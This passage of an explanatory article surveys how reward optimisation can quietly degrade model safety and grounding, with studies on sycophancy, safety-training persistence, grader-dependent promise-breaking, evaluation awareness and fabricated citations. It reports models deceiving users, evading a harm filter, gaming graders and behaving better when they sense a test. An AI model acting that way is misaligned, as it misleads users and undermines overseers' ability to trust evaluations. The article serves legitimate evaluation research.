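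Standard benchmarks largely missed the harm. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test on the therapy models, with lower scores being better.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| All users vulnerable, safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

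The last row is the most worrying. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75 per cent of it in some runs. This did little to reduce harmful answers in therapy conversations, yet the model scored better on benchmarks than it had before any of the training.

Filtering worked somewhat better. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it flagged as harmful before the chatbot trained on them, and this often reduced the harm. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. It told one user who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles can be tiring, which a judge is less likely to flag than a false confirmation.

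Williams and colleagues prompted the simulated users to reward harm, so the study can't show how many real users would do the same. The memory also made vulnerable users unusually easy to identify. In follow-up experiments where half the users were vulnerable, subtler cues were sometimes enough for the chatbot to identify them, although it had slightly more trouble telling users apart.

### Does safety training survive later optimisation?

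In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot with safety training lost much of its good behaviour. Plaut cites similar findings from other work. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that further training on harmless data could weaken a chat model's refusals, though less than training on hostile examples did. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues found that training search agents for helpfulness made them less safe, and Hahm and colleagues reported a similar result for training meant to improve agents' skills.

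Plaut expected to see this on ToolEmu too. But the four open models he chose, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, were already unsafe there because they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Their developers' safety training had not prevented this, so he gave them safety training himself, then helpfulness training. Both rounds used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a direct alignment method, on pairs of attempts at the same task. He trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, using a different judge model from the one that had scored the training data.

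He then calculated how much of the safety gain persisted:

persistence = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

A value of 1 means that helpfulness training did no damage to the safety gain, and 0 means that it erased the gain. The average was 0.84 at both strengths of KL penalty, with results for individual models between 0.64 and 1.05. Helpfulness was much more fragile, with only 4 to 11 per cent of its gain persisting when Plaut trained for helpfulness first and safety second.

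Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies define safety. The earlier studies mostly tested whether a model refuses harmful requests, where a safe answer is unhelpful by design. In ToolEmu, a careful agent can still be helpful. Asking for the metformin dose scored 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, so training for helpfulness was less likely to remove the habit of asking. Plaut suggests this kind of overlap between safety and helpfulness as an explanation. The therapy simulation had no such overlap, because vulnerable users marked down every sound answer.

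The safety training also differed. Plaut's models learned safety on the same kind of task he later tested them on, immediately before the helpfulness training. General safety data did little to make Williams and colleagues' chatbot safer, perhaps because it didn't cover the situations in which users rewarded harm. But OpenAI added a small fraction of examples that reward beneficial traits to an otherwise standard reinforcement-learning mix, and reports broad improvements in alignment beyond those examples. Safety data can therefore have wide effects when the rest of the training doesn't reward unsafe behavior.

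The strength of the optimisation may matter most. Plaut used a fixed collection of attempts from 27 models, whereas Williams and colleagues trained on their chatbot's own latest conversations in every round, so any manipulation that earned a good rating could grow. Plaut's second round raised helpfulness only slightly, and he hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. Across all his training runs, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77). On that pattern, a small gain in helpfulness would reduce safety only a little, and a larger gain might reduce it much more.

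Safety still falls when 84 per cent of the effect of safety training persists. If safety training alone produced a score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone produced 1.5, the model would end at 2.34, a loss of 0.16. Whether that is acceptable depends on how large a loss the margin allows.

### Good behaviour that depends on the grader

Sometimes a model behaves well because it expects a reward for doing so. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs.

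Researchers took an early and a late checkpoint from a reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned the other on documents that swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

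| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In separate tests of coding style, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while sensitivity to conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This suggests that the late checkpoint hadn't merely absorbed the documents better, since that should also have made it more sensitive to those other conflicts.

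The checkpoints had received no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show that capability training erodes safety training. But it does show that a safety score measured under one condition can mislead. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, so a test under that condition alone would have made it look trustworthy.

### Comparing safety before and after

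The basic comparison is to run the baseline and the candidate with the same prompts, tools and system message, and measure the violation rate and over-refusal rate of each. A model can do well on one rate and badly on the other. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Interpreting that rise also requires knowing how often each model refuses legitimate security work. Wan and colleagues tested two defences that each cut GPT-4's unsafe runs from 22 to 7 per cent, but one lowered its helpfulness score from 7.6 to 7.3, while the other lowered it to 4.2.

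#### Choosing the prompts

Using the same prompts for each version lets developers compare versions, but they may end up fixing only the failures those prompts reveal. New prompts test whether the fixes work more widely. OpenAI tested Astra with both jailbreaks from earlier testing and new automated attacks. In a later revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training.

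Developers need to run the baseline on fresh prompts too, because a safer model could appear worse if a developer compared its scores on a harder test with its predecessor's old scores. Anthropic, for example, updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new forms of attack.

Some tests need to be full conversations, because a model may refuse a harmful request at first and give in later, or notice the user's purpose only after helping for several turns. Agent tasks should include legitimate requests with missing information, like the one for metformin, and the score should depend on what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

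#### Checking the judge

Wan and colleagues' judge model, GPT-4o, agreed with people 92.5 per cent of the time, which may be too low for measuring rare violations. Suppose a judge catches 92.5 per cent of real violations and wrongly flags 7.5 per cent of acceptable answers. If the true violation rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, the share of answers the judge flags rises by less than a fifth, from 9.2 to 10.9 per cent.

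When people have labelled enough answers to estimate both error rates, a developer can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of violations caught − false-alarm rate)

For the first case, that gives (0.092 − 0.075) / (0.925 − 0.075) = 0.02.

The judge's error rates may differ between the two versions, especially if optimisation has made harmful answers subtler. Suppose the judge raises no false alarms and catches 90 per cent of the baseline's violations but only 60 per cent of the candidate's. If the true violation rate rises from 4 to 6 per cent, the measured rate is 3.6 per cent for both. People should therefore label answers from each version, including some that the judge passed.

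#### Looking for affected groups

Safety results, like other metrics, need breaking down by user group and type of request. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed about as well as earlier models on its safety tests overall, but worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm.

When developers can't name the vulnerable group in advance, they can send the same message with different user histories, as in the example of the two users who had lost their tempers, and check whether the advice changes in ways the histories don't justify. Williams and colleagues also recommend inspecting outputs on the kinds of conversation used in training, because general benchmarks may not include the cues that trigger the harm. Both checks need large samples if the harm is rare.

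### Claude Mythos 5.1 and its predecessors

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers most of these comparisons. The two products share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Anthropic tested the Mythos version on the measures below.

| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Harmless requests on sensitive topics | Rarely refused |
| Harmful requests in one message | Undesirable answers somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
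| Harmful requests over several turns | About as good as Mythos 5 |
| Malicious coding and computer-use requests | Refused about as often as by recent Claude models |
| Honesty under pressure | Worse than recent Claude models |
| Automated audit of misaligned behaviour | Better than Mythos 5, slightly worse than Opus 5 |

Meanwhile, the new model matched or exceeded Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task. Anyone who looked only at capability, cost and over-refusal would have seen nothing wrong. The safety loss appeared in single-message tests but not in multi-turn ones, so testing only multi-turn conversations could have missed it.

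The audit result also depends on the baseline, since Mythos 5.1 improved on one predecessor and fell slightly behind another. A developer has to choose the baseline before seeing the results, or they could easily pick the one that makes the new model look better.

The safety instructions on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that builds on the model without those instructions may not get the same protection, so developers need to test both the model and the finished product. This comparison of successive models can't show that a learned reward caused any of the changes, because the models differ in many other ways. Anthropic has since released a newer version, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

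### When the candidate recognises the test

A candidate may also look safer because it is better at recognising tests. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41 to 51 per cent of Astra's samples included a statement that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

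Astra's stated awareness of the test probably can't explain such a large drop. Even if it recognised the test in 51 per cent of the labelling runs and behaved well in all of them, its misbehaviour rate in the remaining runs would be only about 0.35 per cent. It is harder to rule out that Astra recognised the test in other runs without saying so.

Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for unspoken awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell how much of any difference between the two versions' audit scores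 would remain in ordinary use.

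## How can a higher reward hide a loss of grounding?

People can often recognise a harmful answer by reading it, but they have to open the sources to find out whether an answer misreports them, which takes much longer. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the response can't check the sources. Meta also knew that P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Training can therefore favour answers that only look well supported.

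### Grounding, accuracy and abstention

An answer is grounded if the system's sources support it, and accurate if it is true. Abstention means declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient.

Imagine a museum assistant that must answer from a leaflet. The leaflet gives the closing time as 6 p.m., but the museum now closes at 5 p.m. The museum also has a lift, which the leaflet doesn't mention.

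| Question | Answer | Grounded? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do you close? | 6 p.m. | Yes | No |
| When do you close? | 5 p.m. | No | Yes |
| Is there a lift? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is there a lift? | The leaflet doesn't say | Abstains | Abstains |

The last answer is the right one for this assistant, though a test that counts only correct answers would give it no credit.

Grounding and accuracy can also move in opposite directions from one model to the next. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy on factual questions rose from 63 to 76 per cent for answers from memory and from 64 to 84 per cent for answers with web search. But the score for long answers that had to keep to a given document fell from 74.2 to 69.0 per cent, more than sampling error would explain. The average over all four parts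 of the benchmark still rose from 62.1 to 68.8, so comparing only the averages would have hidden the fall. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that a reward caused the fall.

### Citations that win votes

*Search Arena* (2025) estimated how citations affect users' choices between answers from search-assisted models. Irrelevant citations increased users' preference for an answer almost as much as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A reward model trained on these choices would probably reward citations whether or not they supported anything.

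Experts who can open the sources seem to choose differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a similar increase in the variety of sources made it 1.8 points more likely. Skywork-Critic, a model trained to act as a reward model, penalised extra citations more heavily, by 12.8 points, although it couldn't see the sources. Optimising against it might produce too few citations. As with length, developers have to measure whether their own reward model favours or penalises citations.

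Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve open models from successive stages of training. Among models trained further after pretraining, asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of responses with a fabricated one from 34 to 74 per cent. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources gave 45 per cent, so length explains only part of the rise. In the three models with no further training, asking for at least two citations cut the share from 9 per cent to less than 1, but these models often ignored the request and cited nothing.

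The reward may not have caused this, because most of the difference between early and late models was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. The models may also have been following the request for citations. Naboulsi's answer to whether this was reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven".

### No credit for "I don't know"

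As Fein and colleagues' tests suggest, expressing doubt can cost a correct answer reward. A reward for correct final answers has a simpler flaw. If a right answer earns 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average. Guessing then pays even at odds of a thousand to one. If a wrong answer costs c, guessing pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

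With c = 1, the model should guess only if it is more likely right than wrong. Few benchmarks score answers this way. Among the influential evaluations that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed, only WildBench gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect of such a reward in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They took about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some unanswerable. The model could delete a necessary condition, make one vague or unrealistic, refer to something the problem never introduced, or remove the question.

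In one problem, consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 are on a blackboard, someone erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The numbers must run from 1 to 69, and the missing one is 7. If the problem doesn't say where the numbers start, they could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 missing, so the problem has no single answer. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

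Shi and colleagues trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the original problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. After training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions on all three test sets, and in the worst cases the refusal rate fell by more than 80 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30 per cent of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 per cent after. These falls are large in relative terms, but the models were already poor at abstaining before training.

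The researchers then repeated the training after replacing 10 per cent of the original problems with unanswerable ones. On those problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares the models trained with and without this mix.

| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K (school problems) | Accuracy, AMC23 (competition problems) |
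|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the models learned to abstain on most unanswerable questions. The smallest hardly improved until unanswerable problems made up 30 per cent of its training. Shi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, which fits most of their tests, but the Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on AMC23. That test has only 40 problems, so the figures are rough even with eight runs of each.

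The results on factual questions are less convincing than they look because all five sets of answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100 per cent for refusal without lowering its scores on the answerable questions. A fair test would include factual questions that the model can answer and count how many it refuses.

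The reward was also a fixed rule, so this experiment shows the harm of leaving abstention out of a reward, but it doesn't show what happens when a learned reward misjudges abstention.

Training a model to abstain works better for some errors than for others. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated errors that had little to do with what a model had learned about a subject from errors that came from a strong but misleading association. For example, a model might give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago because his name and the city so often appear together. Inside the model, recalling a false association looked much like recalling a fact. After refusal training, the model declined 82 per cent of the questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 33 per cent of those that had produced associated ones.

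### A legal model that stopped giving answers

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for lawyer-like responses. They counted the citations, legal terms and words in each response, and expressed each count in standard deviations from the original model's average, capped at three. The reward was the sum of these scores, weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and did not include correctness. They then tested the model on 320 held-out questions.

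| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell by 43 points because most responses no longer contained an answer. The prompt's instructions were to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and responses could not exceed 256 tokens. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which would not fit within that limit, so the model wrote until it was cut off and often never reached the answer. It may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer. A test with a higher token limit would help separate the two explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk leave that to future work.

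The experiment provides little evidence about legal ability. The original model did no better than a coin toss, and the 65.7 per cent measured afterwards comes from about 35 answers, with a 95 per cent interval from 49 to 79 per cent.

The decline began early. Sahoo and Shenk tested three checkpoints from the first tenth of training on a smaller set of 84 questions.

| Training step (of 476) | Approximate KL | Reward | Accuracy | Lawyerly appearance (0 to 1) |
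|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% | 0.890 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% | 0.916 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% | 0.937 |

The first drop in accuracy is only five questions and could be chance, but by step 45 the model answered 14 fewer questions correctly. In Gao and colleagues' experiment the gold score rose before it fell, but accuracy showed no such rise at these checkpoints. The appearance score was meant to warn of over-optimisation, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also favoured. By the end of training it was close to its maximum for nearly every response, so it could no longer be used to separate good responses from bad.

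#### The divergence measure

To track the problem during training, Sahoo and Shenk calculated the correlation between the reward and a correctness score over a sliding window of responses. They call this the Goodhart Divergence Metric. A value near 1 means that higher-reward responses tend to be more correct, and a value near 0 means that they tend to be no more correct than lower-reward ones.

The metric ended at −0.02, but it had hovered around zero throughout. It correctly showed that the reward never measured correctness. The experiment doesn't show whether the metric would detect a good reward becoming unreliable, which is the harder problem with learned rewards. A correlation can also miss a general decline, because it wouldn't change if every response became worse by the same amount.

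The correctness score also hid most of the damage. It gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, 50 per cent of answers were right and 40 per cent wrong, so the average score was 0.10. After training, 7.2 per cent were right and 3.7 per cent wrong, so the average was about 0.03. The score fell by only 0.07, while the share of correct answers fell by 0.43. Under this scoring, a model that never answers does as well as one that guesses at random, so developers need to log the answer rate separately.

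The hand-made reward also limits the conclusions. Sahoo and Shenk gave citations the largest weight, but a reward model trained on lawyers' preferences might not. Such a model would probably also give a lower score to a response that stops before its conclusion. Sahoo and Shenk trained one model once, so the result is best read as a demonstration of what a reward based on appearance can do.

The extra citations were not evidence of grounding either. Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses to the smaller set, and all 12 passed a format check. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times. A reader has to search a legal database to find out whether such a case exists, and then read the case to see whether it supports the argument.

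### Checking an answer claim by claim

A single verdict on a long answer can't distinguish one unsupported detail from ten. Evaluators therefore usually work in three steps.

1. Split the answer into claims small enough to check separately. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) gives the example "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit", which contains three.
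2. Compare each claim with the sources and record whether they support it. If the claim has a citation, check the cited passage as well. Record separately whether the claim is true, so that grounding and accuracy don't get mixed up.
3. Calculate three figures:
   - supported share = claims that the sources support / all factual claims
   - citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations
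   - citation recall = claims that their own citations fully support / claims that need a citation

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) attributes claim-level citation precision and recall to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark. In the invented example below, every claim needs a citation. The baseline cites a source for eight of its ten claims, and six of those citations are good.

| | Baseline | Candidate |
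|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 10 | 4 |
| Claims the sources support | 8 | 4 |
| Supported share | 80% | 100% |
| Citation precision | 6 of 8 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Citation recall | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

The candidate is better on all three percentages, but it gives the user half as much supported information.

Benchmarks apply these definitions differently. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives zero recall to a claim that needs a citation and has none, but its precision test accepts a passage that supports only some of the claim's key points. *AstaBench* (2025) lets neighbouring sentences share citations. If only a source's title is available, it accepts the citation when the title looks relevant, so a decorative citation could easily pass. Developers should therefore compare two versions under the same rules and be wary of comparing scores across benchmarks.

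Even strong systems have had plenty of room to get worse at grounding. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity. The best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality and 68 per cent for factual accuracy.

### Raising the supported share without helping the user

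One example in the FACTS benchmark is a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell. The response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The company's report fully supports this response, but the response is useless because it doesn't name the challenges. Cheng and colleagues therefore use judge models to find responses that don't address the request, and count those responses as inaccurate.

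In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward based on the share of its claims that web search results supported. This measures accuracy more than grounding, but the calculation has the same weakness.

| Training | Supported share | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
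| Imitation of responses with the highest supported share | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Reward for supported share | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reward for supported share and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reward for supported share and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Imitation raised the share of claims that were supported partly by making answers less detailed, and the answers contained a quarter fewer supported claims. Rewarding the supported share alone did not shorten answers this way. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, so an answer with one supported claim and no others scored only 0.5, while an answer with nine out of nine supported scored 0.9.

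The model also raised its score by adding true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, it answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by identifying him as an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding the number of supported claims made this worse. Both figures went up, but the judge, GPT-4o, preferred the answers less often. Including overall quality in the reward largely fixed the problem, although Chen and colleagues had no human ratings to confirm this.

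Abstention can also distort the figures. In the FACTS test of knowledge from memory, GPT-5 answered 55.7 per cent of questions correctly and OpenAI's older o3 answered 57.0 per cent. But GPT-5 declined 13.3 per cent and o3 only 1.9 per cent, so GPT-5's share of wrong answers was about ten percentage points lower. Counting only attempted questions can instead favour a model that declines often. GPT-5 mini was right on 49.6 per cent of its attempts, slightly ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus at 47.4 per cent, but it declined two thirds of the questions and answered half as many correctly as Claude 4.1 Opus.

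A margin on the supported share alone would therefore let through a candidate whose answers had become vague or irrelevant, or that had started declining to answer. Developers should also check the number of relevant supported claims and the abstention rate, measured separately for questions that can and can't be answered from the sources.

### How often the judge is wrong

Cheng and colleagues compared their judge models with human ratings of 320 responses, 68 of which people had found ungrounded. Their published precision and recall imply the following counts.

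| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

These were the best combinations of judge and prompt tested. If the error rates stayed the same, a real rise of 10 percentage points in ungrounded responses would move the two judges' average by less than 4 points, so a test with these judges could easily miss a moderate loss of grounding.

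Judging one claim at a time may be easier. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 claims that one annotator had marked as unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one. The models raised few false alarms on the other 55. But GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a second annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement.

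The labels used to test a judge can also mislead. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), an automatic label recorded only whether an answer had adopted one particular false claim, while the judge models checked for any factual error. People reviewed 25 answers that judges had flagged but the label had marked as avoiding the claim, and found no false alarms. In 22 cases, the judge had found a different, real error.

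A claim-by-claim check can miss a false claim because it judges only the claims extracted from an answer. *GANDR* (2026) compared a legal claim checker with two law-trained annotators and found that the checker caught 87.5 per cent of the claims they questioned. But the annotators also saw only the claims that the software had extracted, so neither they nor the checker could have caught a false claim that it had dropped.

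Asking a judge which of two answers it prefers cannot replace these checks. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), a judge without access to the evidence chose the first answer in 83 per cent of comparisons, and tended to prefer fluent ungrounded text to text that a verifier had checked.

Automatic citation lookups can also be wrong. Naboulsi's database search agreed with human labels only 46 per cent of the time, partly because it couldn't distinguish works that don't exist from works missing from the databases. A judge model with web access resolved many of these cases, but its searches became less reliable during the study and it began to reject real works. If a developer had checked the baseline before that happened and the candidate afterwards, the candidate would have seemed to fabricate more citations. Developers can avoid this by mixing answers from both versions and judging them over the same period.

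## How large a loss should be allowed?

Few candidates match the baseline on every guardrail metric, so a developer who rejected every loss would release almost nothing. A margin is the largest loss, relative to the baseline, that the developer will accept on one metric. A ceiling is a fixed maximum for a harmful quantity, whatever the baseline's value.

Developers should set both before they see any results. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, warns that a team that waits will explain away every regression. According to Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?*, the company's testing platform lets teams set shared margins for all experiments in a product area.

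The table gives limits for a hypothetical support assistant that answers from retrieved documents. The assistant handles 100,000 requests a month and completes 75 per cent of them. All figures in the table and in the calculations that follow are illustrative.

| Metric | Baseline | Limit | Value at the limit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p95 latency | 6.0 s | +5% | 6.3 s | Leaves room below the 7 s promised to customers |
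| Cost per successful task | $0.040 | +10% | $0.044 | Fits a computing budget of about $3,300 a month |
| Violation rate | 0.2% | Ceiling of 0.3% | 0.3% | Staff can put right three violations a month |
| Supported claims | 94% | −1 percentage point | 93% | Staff can handle 250 more corrections a month |

### What users notice and what contracts promise

A limit on latency should depend on how waiting affects people, but the evidence conflicts. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan and Yin (2026) made people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's first token. The study had 240 participants, according to NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*. Those who waited two seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer. But *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual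 Agents* (2025) found that people rated slower virtual agents as less competent and less engaging, and were less willing to talk to them again. People may take a pause as a sign of careful thought when they ask for written advice, but find it awkward in a conversation.

Intercom tested delays on real customers using Fin, the support agent it sells. *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) reports that adding 5 to 20 seconds to a tenth of conversations raised the resolution rate by up to 2 percentage points. Most of the rise came from conversations in which the customer received an answer, left no feedback and didn't ask for a person, which could include customers who gave up waiting. But slightly more customers also clicked to confirm that the answer had helped, and satisfaction scores showed no clear change.

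Intercom charges for each resolution, so its main business metric gave it no reason to limit latency. It made Fin faster anyway, because the businesses that pay for Fin want their users to have a good experience. A company in that position has to decide for itself how much waiting is acceptable.

A contract can supply a firmer number if it covers the right quantity. OpenAI sells a service tier with a latency commitment of "99% > 50 tokens per second" for GPT-5.5. A candidate that gives longer answers could meet that commitment and still make users wait longer for a complete answer. Microsoft calculates its speed targets from median latency over five-minute periods, so they don't limit the slowest requests.

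The imagined company has promised its customers that 95 per cent of complete answers will arrive within 7 seconds. If that were the only limit, one candidate could use up the whole remaining second. The 5 per cent margin keeps 0.7 seconds in reserve for busy periods.

### How much the system varies by itself

Two runs of the same system rarely give the same result. Saberidokht, in *From weeks to a day*, reports that at Airbnb the same judge model's scores drift by about 1 per cent between runs on the same data, while the real differences between versions are only 1 to 3 per cent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that the success rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run chosen. The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. In Anthropic's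 *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the setups with the most and least resources differed by 6 points on one benchmark.

Developers can measure this variation with an A/A test, which compares the baseline with itself. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* recommends a version that uses data from before the experiment to check whether the two groups of users already differed.

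The allowed loss should not be set by the normal variation, because the limit would then depend on the size of the test, and a team could loosen it by collecting less data. Suppose a team checks 1,000 independent claims from each version of the support assistant, and 94 per cent are supported. Chance alone would usually produce a difference of up to 2.1 percentage points. With 100,000 claims from each, the figure is 0.2 points. A real loss of one point would harm users equally in both cases, but it would exceed the limit only in the larger test.

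Normal variation shows whether a test is precise enough to apply a limit. Spotify points out that if a margin is smaller than the test can detect, even a harmless change will rarely pass. If the assistant's judge drifted as much as Airbnb's, the drift alone could be as large as the entire one-point margin for supported claims.

The team should then improve the measurement before it considers a wider margin. Saberidokht's system stores the judge's score for each output, so identical outputs get the same score. This removes a lot of noise, because more than half of the outputs from Airbnb's competing versions were identical. However, it also preserves any mistake the judge made the first time.

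### What the gain is worth

Developers can also work out a margin from the value of the improvement they expect. Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, argues that the main benefit of setting a margin is that it makes a team state how much it will give up on one metric to improve another. If the team can put a price on each loss, the margins should satisfy

value of the expected gain > sum of (margin × price per unit of loss)

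A gain in learned reward has no price of its own, so the team has to express it as an outcome, such as completed tasks. Suppose each failed task costs the imagined company $2 in staff time. Completing one percentage point more tasks then saves 2 cents per request. The company values a second of a customer's time at 1 cent. It values an unsupported claim at 10 cents, because one in twenty leads to a $2 correction. Each answer contains five factual claims. If a candidate used up all three margins, the losses per request would be:

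- 0.3 seconds more waiting on every answer: 0.3 cents
- $0.004 more per successful task, with 75 per cent of tasks successful: 0.3 cents
- 0.05 more unsupported claims per answer: 0.5 cents

The total is 1.1 cents, so the candidate would have to complete at least 0.55 percentage points more tasks to be worth releasing, even though it passes each separate limit.

The margins should be tighter than the break-even point set by the exchange rate, because a release at that point is worth nothing. With a gain of 2 cents and the latency and grounding margins used up, computing costs could rise by 1.2 cents per request, or 40 per cent, before the benefit disappeared. The company's budget allows a rise of only 10 per cent. The candidate in the earlier cost example, at $0.055 per success, would exceed this limit even though it saved money after counting repairs. If the company expects a gain that large,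 it should increase the budget before the test.

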